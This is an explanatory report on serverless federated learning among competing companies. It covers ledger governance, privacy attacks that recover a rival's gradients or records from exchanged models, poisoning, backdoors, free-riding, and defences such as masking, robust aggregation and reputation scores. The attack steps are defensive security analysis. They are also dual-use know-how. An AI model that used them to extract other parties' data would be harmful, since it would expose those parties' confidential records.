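A ledger entry is good evidence that someone with A's key signed a particular file, that the validators accepted the entry before later ones, and that nobody has changed the entry since. If A denies sending an update, B can compare the stored file with the recorded hash. The vendors could settle their argument over round 40 this way if someone had kept the file.

The entry is not evidence that the update was honest or the data real. C can train on invented records, or report 12,000 records when it has 6,000, and its signature will still be valid. The ledger permanently and accurately records what C submitted, which may help the others hold C responsible if they discover the deception, but they need other methods to discover it, such as the scoring in UnifyFL.

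A hash also does not show that a platform averaged the updates correctly. The hashes of 2, 4, 5 and 4.4 look like four unrelated strings, and only someone who has the numbers can check that 4.4 is the weighted average of the other three. Elmahallawy and Akbarfam criticise some earlier designs for lacking a cryptographic link between the recorded updates and the shared model, but they do not describe one for OrbitChain. The tags that Bottoni and colleagues attach to updates could provide such a link.

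Omissions are even harder to prove. If C's platform ignores an update from A's satellite, the ledger has no entry for it, just as if A had sent nothing. A would need a signed receipt or would have to send every update to several validators at once.

The record also lasts only as long as somebody stores it. HPE's software does not preserve the blockchain by default, so members that want to keep it have to set up permanent storage themselves. Keeping it for ever can cause legal problems, because people may have a right to have their data erased.

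A, B and C could get most of this evidence without a ledger. Each could send the other two a signed hash of its update, and all three could sign a summary at the end of the round and keep a copy. That summary would be at least as convincing as a ledger entry. One absent vendor would delay it, but would also delay a ledger that needs all three signatures. A ledger is more useful in a larger group, where the other members can keep recording entries while a few are offline. MELLODDY, a project in which ten competing drug companies trained models together, used a ledger.

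### Who controls the ledger?

An operator can expel a participant on its own. In a ledger, this power belongs to whichever group of validators can change the list of members. UnifyFL uses Clique, a set of rules that Szilágyi (2017) proposed in *EIP-225* for an Ethereum test network. Under Clique, more than half of the validators can add or remove a validator, and the change takes effect immediately. In one of the proposal's test cases, two of three validators remove the third. With four validators, a removal takes three votes.

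For three vendors, this means that C now needs B's help to expel A. Helping C might also lead to B's own expulsion. Suppose that B and C vote to admit a subsidiary of C as a fourth validator, and that these three then vote to admit a second subsidiary. C now controls three of the five votes, so it can expel both A and B. Szilágyi accepts that the rules offer no protection once malicious validators have 51% of the votes, writing that "it's game over anyway". *Proof-of-authority (PoA)*, a page on Ethereum's website, also warns that malicious validators could reorganise the chain or censor entries.

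Besu no longer supports Clique, but the rules that replaced it still let existing validators vote on who may join or leave. OrbitChain starts with a predetermined list of validators, and its paper gives no procedure for choosing or replacing them. The vendors could prevent a takeover by giving each company one vote, however many machines it runs, and requiring everyone's consent to new members.

They also need to decide who writes the smart contracts and who may change them. In UnifyFL, the contract opens and closes the periods for submitting models, picks the scorers and, in the mode where members wait for one another, rejects late scores. An operator would otherwise make these decisions. If C wrote the contract, it could set deadlines that shut A out, or include a function that lets C alone redirect everyone to a new version. A and B can read the code before they join, which most participants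 can't do with a central server, but they have to understand it and agree on how many signatures a change requires.

One member usually has to set up the network. In HPE's system, the Sentinel node starts the blockchain and installs the smart contracts. Afterwards it has no special role, and since a 2023 HPE release any other network node can take over admitting new nodes. The server that checks the software's licences keeps its special role for longer, and there is typically only one. ODELIA's *Getting started*, a guide to setting up a Swarm Learning network, says that only one member needs to provide it.

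The members also depend on HPE, which makes the software. The software lets users choose among three ways of merging models but not write their own, and it uses a patented method to merge the contributions of slow participants. HPE now offers Swarm Learning only as a community edition. If three vendors had built a joint product on it, they would have to rely on HPE for new versions or replace the software, even though they never made HPE the operator.

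## Does removing the server protect the data better?

Vendors might accept the extra agreements that serverless training requires if it kept their data safer. Researchers disagree about whether it does. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) studied the standard method, D-PSGD, and concluded that it "does not offer any security advantage" over training with a central server. Two papers from 2024 reached the opposite conclusion, with mathematical proofs. The papers studied different training methods and attackers, and compared decentralised training with different kinds of central server.

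### Why a neighbour's model gives more away than a shared one

With a central server, a participant sees only the shared model, but in D-PSGD it receives a separate model from each neighbour. Pasquini and colleagues describe two effects of this change.

Until all the models agree, each one mostly reflects its owner's data and that of close neighbours, an effect called local generalisation. Suppose the members form a chain, and each gives equal weight to its own model and those next to it. The second member's update reaches the first at half its strength, while the fifth member's passes through four averages and reaches the first at 1/54 of its strength. The second member's model is therefore far more informative about that member's records than a full average would be.

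The other effect is system knowledge. A member with many neighbours sees many separate models and can compare them to isolate what one neighbour contributed. Adding links weakens the first effect but strengthens this one, so no topology avoids both.

Pasquini and colleagues measured the first effect with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Their attacker looked at the model's confidence in the right answer, which tends to be higher for records the model has trained on. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on three standard sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10), divided evenly and at random among the members. The main networks were a grid of 36 members with four neighbours each and a social network of 32 members with 5.74 neighbours on average. They ran each test 16 times with a randomly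 chosen attacker.

The attack was more accurate on a neighbour's model than on the shared model from a central server, but this difference disappeared once all the members' models were the same. It was larger in sparse networks of 64 and 128 members, and smaller when each member had more neighbours. When the system as a whole did not overfit (it did as well on new images as on its training images), the neighbour's model still leaked, while the shared model leaked almost nothing. The paper presents these results almost entirely as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

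Leakage also increased when members took two or three training steps between exchanges instead of one. Extra local steps make it harder to reconstruct a record from an update, but here they made it easier to tell whether a neighbour had a given record. A company that wants to know whether a certain customer buys from its rival only needs to detect that customer's record, not reconstruct it.

### When a neighbour can recover a gradient

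Reconstructing records requires the victim's gradient, and a neighbour in D-PSGD receives only the trained model. To get the gradient, it has to subtract the parameters with which the victim began the round. Pasquini and colleagues list three situations in which it knows them:

- in the first round, if everyone starts from the same parameters
- once all the models agree
- in any later round, if the attacker exchanges models with all of the victim's other neighbours, because it can then compute the victim's average itself.

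The last condition always holds in a full mesh. Suppose A, B and C all start with a parameter of 3, and training moves it to 2, 4 and 5 respectively. A receives B's 4, subtracts 3, and learns that B's update was +1. All three then average to 3.67. If B sends 4.1 in the next round, A subtracts 3.67 and gets an update of +0.43. Dividing B's update by the learning rate and reversing the sign gives B's gradient.

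In the ring of four from the earlier example, A doesn't receive C's model, so it can't calculate B's starting point this way unless it adds a link to C. It doesn't need a map of the network, because it can try averaging different combinations of the models it has received until one comes close to what B sent next.

An attacker who has the gradient can do what a curious server could. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed recognisable images from batches of 16 photographs, matching what a server could recover under the same conditions. The practical limits on such attacks, including large batches and well-trained deep models, therefore apply to neighbours too.

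A neighbour that breaks the rules can go further and control another vendor's model. Suppose B is about to average its own 4 with C's 5 and whatever A sends. If A waits until it has seen both numbers, it can choose B's average. To make it 10, for example, A sends 21, because (4 + 5 + 21) / 3 = 10. A can plant the kind of altered model that Fowl and colleagues used to extract exact copies of records this way. If everyone has to send at the same moment, A can use the previous round's numbers instead. In the paper's test, this still gave the attacker at least 98.7% control over the victim's model. However, B could notice a value as odd as 21, and the contract could require vendors to check what they receive.

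### Members that never exchange anything

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) showed that a vendor's data may still be exposed to rivals at the far side of the network, even if the vendor exchanges models only with companies it trusts.

Their attack is easiest to follow when members only average fixed numbers. In the earlier ring of four, which began with 0, 4, 8 and 12, A and C exchanged nothing. But B first sends A its original 4 and then its new average, which is also 4. A knows that this average came from its own 0, B's 4 and C's unknown number, so it solves

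$$\frac{0 + 4 + x_C}{3} = 4$$

and gets C's 8 exactly.

Every message gives the attacker another equation of this kind. If the attacker knows the network and the averaging weights, it can work out in advance which members' numbers the equations will reveal. Members could run the same calculation before training to see how exposed a proposed network would leave them. In tests on random networks and on a network of Facebook friends, attackers with more neighbours could reconstruct more members' numbers, with a correlation of 0.94 in both cases.

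Real training is harder to attack because gradients change every round, which adds unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues treat each member's gradient as a fixed part plus random noise and look for the fixed parts that best fit all the messages. They tested this on a line of 31 members with the attacker at one end. They recovered informative pictures from members up to 28 places away with a simple classifier, and accurate reconstructions of handwritten digits from up to 26 places away with a small neural network.

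The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Each member had a single record, the attack began when the model was nearly finished, and the learning rates in the examples were 0.00001 or less, so the gradients hardly changed. Vendors with thousands of records and larger training steps should be much harder to attack. But an attacking vendor would probably know the network and the weights, since the vendors have to agree on both. The attack also recovers the gradient before trying to recover any record, and a distant rival might learn something about A's customers from the gradient alone.

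### The proof for a different training method

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, found that decentralised training never leaks more than central training and sometimes leaks less. They did not use D-PSGD. Their members jointly minimise the sum of their losses, on the condition that linked members end up with equal models. Two established algorithms, ADMM and PDMM, can solve this problem without a server. In each round, member $i$ computes

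$$w_i = \arg\min_{w} \left( f_i(w) + \sum_{j \in N_i} z_{i|j}^{\top} B_{i|j}\, w + \frac{\rho d_i}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the member's own loss, $N_i$ is the set of its $d_i$ neighbours, and $\rho$ controls the speed of training. $B_{i|j}$ is plus one at one end of a link and minus one at the other. The important term is $z_{i|j}$, a running correction that pulls the models of $i$ and $j$ together. Each pair of neighbours picks random starting values for its corrections and exchanges them over an encrypted channel. After that, members send only the changes in $z$.

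These starting values work rather like masks. Suppose A wants to learn the others' gradients, B's gradient is 1, C's is 2, and B and C share a secret of 50, which in effect B adds to its gradient and C subtracts from its own. A can work out 51 for B and −48 for C. These add up to 3, but A can't tell how the 3 divides between B and C. In the next round the gradients are 0.7 and 1.5, and A gets 50.7 and −48.5, so it also learns that B's gradient fell by 0.3 and C's by 0.5.

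Yu and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something else. If $X_i$ is an honest member's data and $O$ is everything the attackers observe, their main theorem is

$$I(X_i;\, O_{\text{central}}) \ge I(X_i;\, O_{\text{decentralised}})$$

The two sides are equal if the starting values are not random. They are also equal if only one member is honest, as when two of three vendors collude, because the sum of the honest gradients is then that member's own gradient.

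For simple models, removing the server may not protect the data any better. In the earlier machine example, dividing the gradients 0.6 and 1.0 by the third gradient, 0.2, gave the exact record, 3 and 5. If the gradients in the next round are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.15, the changes are −0.15, −0.25 and −0.05. Dividing the first two changes by the third gives 3 and 5 again. Yu and colleagues confirmed this for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, in a network of 60 members.

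Neural networks did show a difference. In a network of 50 members with two images each, attackers reconstructed images less accurately from the changes in the gradients than from the gradients themselves. Reconstructions from the changes got worse as training went on, because the changes shrank towards zero. The changes also revealed less than the gradients in tests with other image sets, larger networks, two other reconstruction attacks and membership inference.

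All these comparisons assume an attacker that sees every individual gradient in the central system. If the updates were masked, the server could recover only their sum, whereas the attacker in the decentralised system sees both the sum and the changes. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer decentralised training to a central server that receives masked updates.

### The comparison that includes masks

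Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, did include that case. They studied a method in which neighbours average their gradients, and they ranked four arrangements by how much an attacker learns about an honest member's gradient:

$$I_{\text{central}} \ge I_{\text{decentralised}} > I_{\text{decentralised, masked}} \ge I_{\text{central, masked}}$$

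The central server leaks most without secure aggregation and least with it. Both "greater or equal" signs become plain equalities in a full mesh.

The proof assumes that the members' gradients are independent and follow the same bell curve. Without secure aggregation, a member sees its neighbours' gradients and no others, so its share of the total depends only on the number of links. With a masked central server and $n$ members, a curious member learns

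$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{n-1}{n-2}$$

bits about each parameter of another member's gradient. (The paper prints an extra constant inside the logarithm, which should cancel out and does not affect the ranking.) Applying these formulas to the earlier networks gives the following averages:

| | 3 vendors, full mesh | 4 in a ring | 36 in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the others' gradients one member sees, no masks | 100% | 67% | 6% |
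| Share of all gradients a server sees, no masks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leak per parameter, masks between neighbours | 0.5 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Leak per parameter, central server with masks | 0.5 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.021 bits |

Ji and colleagues checked the ranking by reconstructing images from ten members' gradients. The reconstructed images were clearest with a server and no masking, least clear with a server and masking, and in between with the two decentralised arrangements.

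The calculation favours decentralised training in two ways. First, it measures what a single attacker sees, but a decentralised network has more potential attackers. In the ring of 36, each member sees only two others' gradients, but together the members have 72 such views, compared with 36 for a server. Second, the theorem counts only one exchange between neighbours. In a sparse network, the method requires members to average the same gradients repeatedly, which is exactly when El Mrini and colleagues can solve for the numbers held by distant members.

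### What the disagreement comes down to

| | Pasquini and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Averaging models | ADMM or PDMM with secret starting values | Averaging gradients |
| What the attacker sees | Its neighbours' models, over one or more rounds | Colluding members' messages and all unencrypted traffic | Its neighbours' gradients, in one exchange |
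| Central system used for comparison | A participant that sees only the shared model, and an unmasked server | An attacker that sees every gradient | A server with and without masks |
| Result for decentralised training | Worse than the participant's view, and sometimes as bad as the server's | Never leaks more | Leaks no more than an unmasked server and no less than a masked one |

Ji and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that Pasquini and colleagues assumed an honest server, although distrust of the server is a main reason for removing it. This is only partly right, because Pasquini and colleagues also compared a neighbour with a curious server and found that the neighbour could become as powerful as the server.

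Ji and colleagues also object that the earlier paper relied on a single membership attack, of a kind other researchers have found unreliable. They ran two such attacks on both systems and got contradictory results. This is a good reason to be cautious about the leakage curves, but it doesn't affect gradient recovery in a full mesh, which needs only subtraction.

The three papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Pasquini et al. and Ji et al. agree that, with plain averaging in a full mesh, every member can learn what an unmasked server would, and that decentralised training can at best protect data as well as a masked server does. The proof for ADMM and PDMM shows that a different algorithm can hide individual gradients without a server, though less completely than masks do. Since three or four vendors would normally use a full mesh, the advantage of sparse networks hardly matters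 to them.

### Hiding updates from neighbours

Neighbours can use secure aggregation among themselves, so that each receives only the average it needs. In a full mesh with equal weights, this protects the data as well as a central server that receives only masked updates. Pasquini and colleagues consider it too demanding, because every member must do a server's work plus the cryptography. This objection is serious for 100 members but minor for three.

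In a sparse network, members receive different averages, and colluding members can compare them. Suppose the vendors in the ring again hold 0, 4, 8 and 12, and that A and B collude:

- A's average is 5.33, so its three numbers add up to 16. Subtracting A's 0 and B's 4 leaves D's 12.
- B's average is 4, so its three numbers add up to 12. Subtracting 0 and 4 leaves C's 8.

In a full mesh, A and B would both learn that the four numbers add up to 24. They could work out that C and D hold 20 between them, but not how much each one holds.

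In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to networks where simple subtraction fails. There, the colluding members see averages that mix several honest members' models, and they know neither the models nor the exact weights used in the averages. Three of the researchers had worked on the 2024 papers that favoured decentralised training.

They exploit the fact that averaging weights are usually simple fractions. Multiplied by a common denominator, weights such as 1/3 and 1/6 become small whole numbers. Cryptographers call the task of recovering hidden numbers from sums with hidden zero-or-one coefficients the hidden subset sum problem, and a related problem covers larger coefficients. The attack goes roughly like this:

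1. The colluders remove every honest member whose model they can find by subtraction.
2. They look for whole-number combinations of their remaining averages that cancel out. These combinations restrict what the hidden weights can be.
3. They use lattice reduction, a method for finding unusually short lists of whole numbers, to produce candidate weights.
4. They discard candidates that break known rules, for example that each member's weights add up to 1.
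5. They use the surviving weights to solve for the honest members' models.

The attack needs at least as many colluders as honest members in the part of the network under attack, and standard methods for such problems need more. The researchers ran 100 trials for each setting and counted a trial as a success if the candidates included all the true weights.

| Members | Links | Colluding | Success rate | Average number of candidates |
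|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 20 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 40 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 40 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

Attackers can succeed in this sense without knowing which of the 1,497 candidate weights are right. They can rule out many of the wrong ones if they know who exchanges models with whom, and some wrong candidates still led to recognisable images. They can recover exact updates only in the first round, when they know that everyone began with the same parameters. In later rounds they recover the honest members' trained models, but not the starting points they need to subtract to get the updates.

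Collusion by 60% of the members is a strong assumption in a large federation. In a small one, fewer colluders can usually succeed with simple subtraction. Yu and colleagues point out that the lattice attack cannot find a unique answer in a full mesh with equal weights, because all the colluders then see the same sum. Vendors that want larger datasets to count for more can scale their losses and keep the averaging weights equal.

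Even a masked full mesh has weak points. Pasquini and colleagues warn that if the protocol tolerates dropouts, a colluding member can pretend the victim has dropped out, obtain a sum without it, and subtract that from the complete sum to isolate the victim's contribution. Cancelling incomplete rounds prevents this. Masks also may not stop a neighbour from overriding another member's model, although Pasquini and colleagues expect them to. In a full mesh, the attacker still learns the previous round's sum, which would probably be enough to cancel most of what the others send.

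### What noise costs without a server

Differential privacy adds noise to limit what anyone can learn, however many members collude or compare rounds. Without a trusted server, members have to add the noise themselves, which reduces accuracy more than if a server added it. Researchers have recently tried to reduce the amount of noise members need.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, used a more precise way to calculate the guarantee. Imagine a rival trying to decide whether B's data included a certain customer. It can raise a false alarm or miss a customer who was there. For every rate of false alarms $\alpha$, a function $f$ gives the lowest rate of misses that any test could achieve. A common version is

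$$f(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a smaller $\mu$ means more privacy. If the rival accepts 5% false alarms and learns nothing from training, it misses 95% of the customers. At $\mu = 1$ it still misses at least 74%, but at $\mu = 3$ the guaranteed minimum is only about 9%.

Li and colleagues calculate a separate privacy guarantee for each pair of members, and apply this to a relay in which each member adds noise before passing the model along a random route. A distant member learns less about the earlier ones because others have added noise by the time the model arrives. The new calculation accounts for how long the model is likely to take to get there. It estimates the leakage more tightly, so members can add less noise and keep the same guarantee.

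They tested this with 256 members, each with 64 images of handwritten digits. The guarantee hid one member's entire dataset from another particular member.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy with the older calculation | Accuracy with the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members linked | 10 | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| All members linked | 5 | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Sparse | 10 | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Sparse | 5 | 64.7% | 79.2% |

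The result clearly improves on the older calculation, but the loss of accuracy is still large. For a rough comparison, Medjadji and colleagues' small full meshes reached about 97% on handwritten digits without noise, though they had far fewer members and more data per member. The guarantees are also loose, since the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148 when $\varepsilon$ is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. With three vendors, the model would return to each of them after a few steps, so distance would offer little extra protection.

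Li and colleagues also analyse a method in which neighbours add secret noise that cancels in the average, along with some ordinary noise that does not. With $n$ members, of whom $q$ collude, the guarantee is

$$\mu = \Delta \sqrt{\frac{1}{(n-q)\,\sigma_{\text{own}}^2} + \frac{1 - \frac{1}{n-q}}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \lambda_2\, \sigma_{\text{secret}}^2}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the maximum size of a contribution, the two $\sigma$ values are the amounts of ordinary and secret noise, and $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the network is. With plenty of secret noise, the second term almost disappears. If one of 36 members is curious, each member then needs about a sixth of the ordinary noise it would otherwise need. If one of three vendors is curious, the reduction is only about 29%. If two of the three collude, there is no reduction.

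### When the neighbour is the rival

Most of this research treats the members as strangers who might try to learn about each other's data. But vendors know who their neighbours are, and those neighbours may be the companies they most want to keep from seeing their data. The table shows who can work out A's update if A, B and C all follow the protocol and every member joins every round.

| Arrangement | On its own | By colluding |
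|---|---|---|
| C runs a server without masks | C | – |
| A neutral host runs a server without masks | The host | B or C, with the host's help |
| Full mesh without masks | B, C | – |
| Server with masks, whoever runs it | Nobody | B and C |
| Full mesh with masks | Nobody | B and C |

If A refuses to let C run an unmasked server because C would read A's updates, an unmasked mesh is worse, because B would read them as well as C. An unmasked server run by a neutral host would at least keep A's updates from both rivals, unless the host helped them.

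With masks, A gets the same protection from curious rivals whether or not there is a server. It may still prefer the mesh, because there is no host that could shut down the training or hand over its logs to a court. In the mesh, though, A has to run the cryptography directly with both rivals and check what each of them sends.

In a larger federation, A might be able to link only to companies that sell to different customers. Its rivals would not receive its models directly, but A would depend on the companies it linked to not to pass anything on. Its rivals would still receive mixtures that contain A's contribution, and might be able to separate it out if the gradients changed slowly enough.

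## Who catches a dishonest participant?

Masks hide an update from rivals but don't prevent a participant from sending a false one. When a server combines the updates, its operator can compare them and leave out the suspicious ones. Without a server, nobody has this job and harmful updates are harder to detect, as Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) point out in *Giskard*, so the vendors have to protect the model themselves.

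### Four ways to cheat

A participant can spoil the shared model by altering its own training records (data poisoning) or by writing a harmful update directly (model poisoning), as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a fraud model could be made to approve every payment with a certain reference number. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the model works normally on records without the trigger.

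A free-rider contributes nothing but still gets the shared model. It can send back the model it received, perhaps with a little noise added to make it look trained.

In a Sybil attack, one party joins under several names to get several votes or several shares of the average. This mainly threatens open networks, since competing companies can look one another up in a business register. Among vendors, the nearest equivalent is a subsidiary that votes with its parent.

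### Why a rival might cheat, and how to make it expensive

Most research on dishonest participants treats them as saboteurs who want to do as much harm as possible. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, instead asked what a profit-seeking competitor would do. In their game, vendor $i$ earns

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j - \lambda_i e_i$$

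where $N$ is the number of vendors, $e_j$ is the squared error of vendor $j$'s final estimate, and $\lambda_i$ is how much $i$ cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' mistakes.

In the simplest version, each vendor sends one estimate to a server, which returns the average. A vendor can add random noise to its estimate before sending it. It can then subtract the noise's effect from the result because it knows what it added, but its rivals can't. Adding more noise therefore always helps the vendor, as long as the others give the average any weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is no stable outcome in which every vendor's distortion is finite, so rational competitors would make the collaboration useless.

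Their remedy is a fine. Each vendor pays in proportion to the squared distance between its message $m_i$ and the average $\bar m$, and the others share the money:

$$p_i = \kappa\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{\kappa}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert^2$$

Honesty is a stable outcome if $\kappa$ exceeds $1/((N-1)^2-1)$, which is 1/3 for three vendors. Suppose vendor B adds noise with an average square of 9. This raises its rivals' squared error by 1 on average, but at $\kappa = 0.5$ it also raises B's expected payment by 1.5.

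The next table applies the formula, with $\kappa = 0.5$, to the parameter from the earlier example.

| Values sent by A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5 (all honest) | pays 0.92 | receives 1.08 | pays 0.17 |
| 2, 13, 5 (B cheats) | pays 0.17 | pays 13.92 | receives 14.08 |
| 4, 4, 5 (A copies the expected answer) | receives 0.08 | receives 0.08 | pays 0.17 |

The fine works against B, but the other two rows show weaknesses. In the first, A is honest but pays because its customers are unusual. Honest vendors' payments average out to zero only if all their data come from the same population. Dorner and colleagues warn that vendors with different data might stay away, although their data could be especially useful. In the last row, A does better sending a guess than reporting its real value. The theory rules out such guesses, but a vendor that has seen the previous round's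 model can easily make one. The scheme therefore deters sabotage better than free-riding.

Dorner and colleagues also tested the scheme on neural networks, using handwriting from 3,597 people and a collection of tweets. When the fine was large enough, cheats did best by adding almost no noise. They didn't show that the scheme withstands collusion, and they expect it to fail against a group large enough to shift the average. Two out of three vendors would be a large enough group.

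Vendors that don't want to exchange money could instead have the server send a noisier result to anyone whose message looks suspicious. But a vendor that ignores the shared result loses nothing from the extra noise, so it can still ruin everyone else's result. The researchers found this gap later, while using a language model to turn their proofs into computer-checkable form.

The version with money doesn't strictly need a server. Vendors could calculate the fines themselves if they sent their messages openly and committed to paying, but then their rivals would see every update.

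### Limiting what one update can do

Vendors can also replace the plain average with a rule that limits each participant's influence. Suppose C sends 500 instead of 5:

| Rule | C sends 5 | C sends 500 | C sends −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.67 | 168.67 | −164.67 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Clipping, calculated by A | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Clipping, calculated by B | 3.67 | 4 | 2.67 |

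The median is the middle value, so C can only move it between 2 and 4. For a whole model, the vendors take the median of each parameter separately.

Clipping limits how far each message can pull the recipient. In ClippedGossip, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) introduced in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, participant $i$ computes

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\left(x_i^t + \text{clip}(x_j^t - x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\right)$$

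where $W_{ij}$ is the averaging weight. If the difference between the two models is longer than $\tau_i$, the clip function shortens it to that length and keeps its direction. The table uses a limit of 2. From A's position at 2, C's 500 counts as a pull of only +2, so A moves to 2 + (2 + 2)/3, or 3.33.

Neither rule removes the motive to cheat. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the average with a median, dishonest participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise, and they still benefited from doing so.

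These rules can also penalise honest participants with unusual data, because they look just like dishonest ones. For the same reason, the share of dishonest participants that any method can withstand shrinks as the honest participants' data diverge. For training with a trusted server, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives an upper limit on that share of $1/(h^2+2)$, where $h$ measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. The limit is a half when $h$ is 0, a third when it is 1, and a sixth when it is 2.

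Lie He and colleagues showed that robust rules can discard honest messages, using a test without any attackers. They formed two groups of participants joined by a single link, and gave one group the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Under three existing robust rules, the first group reached only 50% accuracy, because its members treated the one message from the other group as an outlier and discarded it. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain averaging, because it scales down unusual messages but still uses them.

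### Different lies to different neighbours

A server sends every participant the same result. Without a server, a dishonest participant C can send −500 to A and 500 to B. If A starts at 2, B starts at 4, and each takes the median of all three values, A stays at 2 and B stays at 4. If C repeats this every round, A and B will never agree.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, worked out how many such liars a network can withstand. No method can guarantee that averaging brings honest members closer to their true mean unless

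$$2b < \mu$$

Here $b$ is the largest total weight that dishonest neighbours have at any honest member, and $\mu$ measures how well the honest members are connected to one another. In a full mesh with equal weights, the condition requires honest members to outnumber dishonest ones by more than two to one.

This is a theoretical limit, and the only methods known to reach it require knowing in advance who is honest. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the published guarantees for ClippedGossip also depend on this knowledge. They propose a practical rule that sets the clipping limit from the data. A member that expects at most one dishonest neighbour finds the neighbour whose model differs second most from its own and shortens any larger difference to that length. In a full mesh, the rule requires more than four honest members for each dishonest one.

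| Members of a full mesh | Dishonest members, theoretical limit | Dishonest members, practical rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 36 | 11 | 7 |

So three vendors that only average with one another have no guarantee against even one liar. But if every vendor signs what it sends, A and B can compare the messages they received from C and prove it if C sent them different ones. Everyone then works from the same three values, as with a server, and the median limits C's influence again. This kind of checking is very inefficient in general, according to He and colleagues, because its traffic grows with the square of the number of members, but the traffic among three companies is trivial.

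In a sparse network, the number of dishonest members matters less than their position. He et al. prove this with two groups of honest members joined by one link, plus a dishonest member with one link to each group. Everyone in the first group holds 0. They receive one message suggesting that the other group also holds 0 and another suggesting that it holds 1, and no algorithm can always tell which is genuine.

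An honest member whose neighbours are mostly dishonest is in a similar position. A ring containing a dishonest member never meets Gaucher and colleagues' condition, because the honest members are then connected only in a line. The researchers recommend adding random links. A vendor that keeps its updates from rivals by exchanging models only with companies it trusts therefore makes the network easier to sabotage.

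### Reputation scores

The rules so far judge each update by itself. A reputation system also uses a participant's past behaviour. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, which Jia and colleagues designed for large open networks, every member has a score

$$r_k = \frac{g_k}{g_k + b_k}$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ count its good and bad rounds. Both start at 1, so a newcomer's score is 0.5. After each round, at least three other members test whether the update makes the model more accurate on a public set of examples, and the majority decides whether it was good. The system multiplies both old counts by 0.95 before adding the new result, so that recent behaviour matters more. A member's aggregation weight is proportional to its number of records times its score.

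Jia and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 rented machines in nine regions, using 200 of the machines to train an image classifier. When 20% of the participants reversed their updates, the model reached 72.6% accuracy. The best decentralised alternative reached 71.4%, and a method with a trusted server that holds its own test data reached 73.1%. Most of these results come from single runs, so the small differences mean little. The scores took about 50 rounds to separate honest machines from unreliable ones, and until then the system did about as well as plain averaging.

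In another test, an attacker added 300 false identities. Members decide whether to accept each new model in votes weighted by reputation, and they still made the right decision 84.2% of the time. The figure was 62.8% when newcomers had to solve a computing puzzle before voting, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. The researchers also tested backdoors but reported only the model's ordinary accuracy, not how often the trigger worked.

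A participant can build up a good reputation and then start cheating. Under the formula, ten good rounds raise a newcomer's score to about 0.94, and it could then cheat for six rounds before a seventh took its score below 0.5. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that a participant could raise its score by choosing only the tasks that suit it.

The designers chose the starting score, the rate of forgetting, the public examples, and the share of votes needed for each type of decision, which ranges from 67% for accepting a round to 90% for changing the protocol. Vendors would have to settle all of these themselves. The examples matter most, because they define what a useful update is. If they resemble C's customers, honest updates from A may look worthless, which would lower A's weight. In a federation of three, A's two rivals would also be among its judges and could outvote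 it.

Each vendor could instead decide for itself whom to trust. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026), members exchange predictions instead of models. Each member sends its neighbours some of its own examples, compares their answers with the correct ones, and learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so nobody has to agree on a shared score. In one network, a small model was right 83.8% of the time alone and 89.9% with its neighbours' help. But the examples come from the member's own labelled data, so a vendor would be sending customer records to its competitors, which federated learning is supposed to avoid.

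### Checking an update that nobody may see

Medians, clipping and reputation tests all need the individual updates, which masks hide. If C sends 500 under a mask, the vendors see a total of 506 instead of 11. They can tell something is wrong but not who caused it. Touat and colleagues describe this as a fundamental tension between robustness and privacy. Adding noise to each update before sending it doesn't resolve the conflict, because honest updates then vary more and a harmful one is harder to spot.

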